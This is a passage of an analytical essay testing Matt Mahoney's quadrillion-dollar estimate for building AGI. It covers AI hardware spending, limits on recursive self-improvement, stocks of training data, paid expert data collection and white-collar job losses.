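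Commitments for later years are larger. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion for those four companies and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). That total is 0.3% of a quadrillion and includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Adding this to Bloomberg's total would probably count some data centers twice, because AI companies rent much of their computing from the large cloud companies.

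Almost all of this money goes on hardware, so it is fairer to compare it with the hardware estimates than with the quadrillion. The four companies' $740 billion is 1.5% of the $50 trillion based on Carlsmith's 10^15, and 0.4% of the $200 trillion based on Mahoney's figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Wachter cites, expects the industry to spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". At $3 trillion a year, buying $50 trillion of hardware at today's prices would take about 17 years. The first chips would wear out long before then, so this would work only if chips kept getting cheaper or spending kept rising.

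## Whether the knowledge has to come from people

In estimating that collecting knowledge would cost $650 trillion, Mahoney assumes that people have to speak or type most of what they know. It would cost far less if machines could work it out for themselves or get it from existing text, pictures and recordings. Mahoney's argument against machines working it out dates from 2008 and is partly mathematical.

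### What a closed program can gain

The argument concerns recursive self-improvement, in which a program produces a better version of itself, which then does the same. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some writers use the term whenever AI models' abilities help produce better models, while others reserve it for cases where this feedback is strong.

Mahoney wanted a narrower meaning of recursive self-improvement. In a September 2008 message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he ruled out any use of outside information that the program didn't have at the start. In his definition, the program must have a goal and be able to test whether its offspring are getting closer to it. He therefore didn't count machine learning, human education or evolution.

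Mahoney formally defined self-improvement in a draft paper, which Yampolskiy summarizes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. A goal is a function *G* that gives every possible output a score. A program has that goal if more running time never lowers its output's score and always eventually raises it. Roughly, one program improves on another if it scores higher in the same running time. A self-improving program *P*1 writes *P*2, which writes *P*3, and so on forever, with each program improving on the last.

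Mahoney wrote a program that met an early version of this definition and called it "rather trivial". He also proved that the algorithmic complexity of the *n*th version, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces it, grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Anyone with the first version can reproduce version *n* by running the series that far, so the only extra information needed is the number *n*, which takes about log2(*n*) bits to write down. After a million rewrites the program can gain only about 20 bits, and after a billion about 30, which is five English words at one bit per character. To gain the billion bits that one person knows, it would have to rewrite itself 2^1,000,000,000 times.

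*Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes an example from Peter de Blanc that shows how trivial this growth in complexity can be. A machine copies itself exactly, except that each copy's model number is one higher than the last. Only finitely many machines are as simple as the original, so an endless series of different machines must eventually include more complex ones. But all the extra complexity is in the digits of the model number.

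Around 2018 Mahoney wrote that he had shown recursive self-improvement in a closed environment to be impossible, but in 2025 he wrote that even very simple programs can do it. Both remarks are consistent with the 2008 work. Simple programs can satisfy its definition of recursive self-improvement, but they learn almost nothing by doing so, and by "impossible" he presumably meant impossible as a shortcut to AGI. Mahoney had conceded in 2008 that the definition was too weak. Denis objected that self-rewriting was an illusion because a program and its data are not really different. Mahoney agreed that by his definitions a self-rewriting program was no different from an ordinary one whose output improves the longer it runs.

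Similarly, Alexander (2020) concludes in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* that an idealized AGI can't create a more intelligent one without outside help, for a particular theoretical kind of intelligence.

Using Mahoney's proof in a cost estimate is a problem because algorithmic complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. DeepMind's AlphaZero started in 2017 with the rules of chess, played against itself, and within hours was stronger than the best existing chess program. A short program containing the rules, the learning method and a seed for the random numbers could reproduce everything AlphaZero learned, so by Mahoney's measure it gained almost nothing, even though it had become a very good chess player. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* accepts the limit on complexity but points out that a program can still look for better ways to make the same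 inferences, which most people would call self-improvement.

Even without this problem, the proof would show only that new information has to come from outside the program. Books, cameras and laboratory experiments are also outside it, and none of them is limited to 150 words a minute.

### The threshold for runaway improvement

In February 2019 Mahoney gave another reason to doubt shortcuts. He argued that building AI takes a whole civilization, so a machine would need the intelligence of one, which he put at 7 billion times human level, before it could improve itself without help. He thought civilization was already improving itself this way, and that this was why the economy and population were growing faster than exponentially. He was wrong about population, whose growth rate has been falling since the late 1960s.

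Goertzel (2019), in *The future of AGI*, replied that 7 billion was obviously an upper bound, and that a machine designed to improve itself might need far less. He seems right about the bound, since most people have nothing to do with building computers and AI companies employ only thousands. But those companies also depend on chip factories, power stations and universities, so many more people are involved than the companies employ, and nobody has measured how many.

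More recent research looks at how strong the feedback is. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it has to grow, which favors acceleration once AI does the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth toward infinity at a definite date is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, because the time needed for each feedback cycle would have to shrink rapidly toward zero.

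Some of the knowledge might come from experiments instead of people. Mahoney argued later in 2019 that nobody can learn faster than they can do experiments, and that experiments on human longevity take decades however fast computers get. He had already pointed out in February that the price of new drugs doubles every nine years. Goertzel expected accurate simulations of biology to end that trend, and said that in any case it was an obstacle to biology and not to AGI. Goertzel's argument is stronger for Mahoney's own goal of automating human labor, because a machine that takes over a pharmacist's job needs to know what pharmacists know but doesn't have to discover drugs.

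### Reading in bulk

Goertzel objected mainly to the speed limit. Face recognition software had learned from huge numbers of photographs at once, and he expected AI to learn from the web the same way once it could understand language. Mahoney himself had said that nobody can learn to recognize a face from words, so the speed of speech was not a good measure of how fast a machine could learn that skill.

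By November 2023 Mahoney had accepted part of this, at least in effect. He wrote that a machine can learn natural language completely from unlabeled text, starting with letters and working up to words, meanings and grammar. This would mean that nobody has to be interviewed about grammar. Two years later he still put the cost at a quadrillion dollars.

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is a word or part of one, about four characters in English, so at one bit per character 300 trillion tokens hold about 1.2×10^15 bits. A billion bits for each of 7 billion people is 7×10^18 bits. The table also shows the cost of having people dictate each amount at 15 bits a second and $5 an hour. The amount for speech is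 based on about 15,000 words per person per day.

| Source | Bits | Share of 7×10^18 | Cost to dictate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text, low estimate | 4×10^14 | 0.006% | $37 billion |
| Public text, central estimate | 1.2×10^15 | 0.017% | $110 billion |
| Public text, high estimate | 4×10^15 | 0.06% | $370 billion |
| Everything 7 billion people say in a year | 2.3×10^17 | 3.3% | $21 trillion |
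| Everything 7 billion people know, no overlap | 7×10^18 | 100% | $650 trillion |

On the central estimate, all public text holds about one part in 6,000 of what people know if no two people know the same things. How strongly this supports Mahoney depends on how much people's knowledge overlaps. If about 6,000 people on average know each fact, public text could hold one copy of everything. That much overlap is plausible for how to fit a boiler, which many thousands of heating engineers know and some have written about, but not for which valve sticks in the basement of a particular school. Public text also repeats a lot, so it holds fewer different facts than 1.2×10^15 bits would allow.

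Goertzel now thinks systems trained mostly on text could do most human jobs. He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that large language models could take over "like 95%" of them, because most don't need fundamental creativity. He doesn't expect such models to reach human-level AGI, but by Mahoney's definition, doing 95% of jobs would be most of the way to AGI. Goertzel's forecasts have been too optimistic before. The 2011 timeline for his OpenCog project put human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021, and the chapter list in Shapira's *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira* now gives his date as 2029.

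Recording people while they work is another way to collect knowledge, and it may weaken the estimate more than the web does. Mahoney counts the cost of paying people for the hours they spend explaining things. Recording a dispatcher's calls and screen takes up no working time, so the extra cost is mostly equipment and any payment needed to get the dispatcher's consent. A person who speaks 15,000 words a day produces a billion bits of speech in about 30 years, though much of that is repetition. A recording also shows what someone did but often not why. In his 2025 essay, Mahoney predicts mass surveillance that tracks every person on the planet. He expects it to make armies obsolete but doesn't mention that it would also collect a great deal of knowledge for almost no money.

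### Working it out

In his 2019 message, Mahoney also estimates how much computation it can take to produce knowledge from nothing. Evolution needed about 10^50 copying and transcription operations over 3.5 billion years to produce human DNA. By his count a brain performs 10^25 operations in a lifetime, so evolution used as many operations as 10^25 brains would in their lifetimes. But evolution searches blindly, and a machine that starts with some information about a problem can skip most of the search.

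On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Interviews could not have collected this proof, because nobody knew it. It took 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

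Claude had learned from mathematics that people had written, and Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By Mahoney's measure, algorithmic complexity, the proof contains very little information, because a short program that tried every possible proof in order would eventually find it. That search would take longer than the sun will last. Almost all the value of the result lies in the time saved, which algorithmic complexity doesn't count.

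In 2008, Mahoney proposed a program that picks a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check, makes randomly altered copies of itself, and competes with them to the death to solve it first. His examples included chess, factoring and code-breaking. He cautioned that nobody had proved that any of these puzzles is really hard, and that programs might find shortcuts through badly chosen ones. Avoiding such puzzles also takes intelligence, which the contest doesn't select for.

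Most office work can't be checked cheaply. If a program writes a reply to an angry customer, someone has to read it to judge whether it will calm the customer down, and they may not find out whether they were right until the customer renews or leaves. At $5 an hour, five minutes of a reviewer's time costs about 42 cents, so a million attempts would cost more than $400,000. Lean, by contrast, can reject a million bad proofs for only the cost of computing. Where people have to judge the results, their time is still a cost, but for checking answers instead of supplying them.

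In the same 2008 message, Mahoney wrote that nobody can define useful output for intelligence above our own level, so we have to rely on outside tests such as the economy, which measures intelligence in dollars. That test works for office work, but it is slow, and the failures affect real customers.

### Paying for what is left

AI companies pay people for knowledge. Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers and bankers to write and grade answers for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying these experts more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. At that rate, it would pay about $550 million a year for about 6.4 million hours of work. Mahoney estimates that collecting everything one person knows takes 18,500 hours, so this would be enough time for about 350 people. Reuters reported that Surge AI, a competitor, had revenue of more than $1 billion in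 2024.

A rate of $85 an hour is 17 times Mahoney's $5. If everyone earned that much for talking, collecting knowledge would cost $11 quadrillion with no overlap in what people know and $1.1 quadrillion with 90% overlap. Paying everyone a specialist's rate would be odd, but the people with the rarest knowledge tend to be expensive, so $5 is probably too low for the knowledge that machines still lack.

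Some of the money goes to building environments where AI can practice. Mechanize plans to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents learn to use a computer, coordinate with others and cope with interruptions. Besiroglu, its founder, told TechCrunch that its immediate focus was white-collar work, according to Slashdot. He put the market at $18 trillion a year in US wages and about $60 trillion worldwide, half of world GDP. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mechanize was offering engineers $500,000 a year to build these environments, and that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

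With a simulated workplace, the same collected knowledge can provide more training. An engineer who knows what a good expense report looks like can write a test for it once, and an agent can then practice against that test a million times. But Mechanize also wants to cover long tasks with no clear criteria for success, and somebody has to supply those criteria. The cost then depends on how many jobs need their own tests, which depends on how much the jobs overlap.

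These sums are small next to the spending on computers. Even $10 billion a year for human knowledge would be little more than 1% of the $740 billion that the four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Mahoney expected knowledge to cost more than everything else combined, but so far it has cost less. That could change, because the web was cheap only because people had already written it for other reasons, and they may have had no reason to write down the knowledge that remains.

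### What has happened to jobs

In December 2025 Mahoney cited the job market as evidence for his estimate. He wrote that the high cost of automating work might be obvious by now, because AI had been around for three years and had "yet to put a dent in the job market".

A test published two months earlier supports his view of what AI could do at the time. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours. AI agents received the same instructions and files. Human judges then compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). The score describes AI in late 2025, and models have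 improved a great deal since then.

It also provides little evidence about the cost of collecting knowledge. A stranger can do a freelance project from written instructions, so the client has already supplied whatever the stranger couldn't know. Agents that fail at these projects mostly lack skill. An office manager's job would test Mahoney's assumption better, because much of what the manager knows about colleagues and suppliers isn't in any instructions.

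A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). By their figures, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to companies not hiring rather than to layoffs, and name AI only as a possible cause.

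AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could do very little office work unsupervised. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI is a better explanation for the later part of the decline, though the totals alone aren't enough to separate the causes.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would be small compared with Mahoney's target. Besiroglu's $18 trillion, divided among roughly 160 million American workers, comes to about $110,000 each. At that rate, the 1.5 million missing jobs would have paid around $170 billion a year, or 0.3% of the world's wages.
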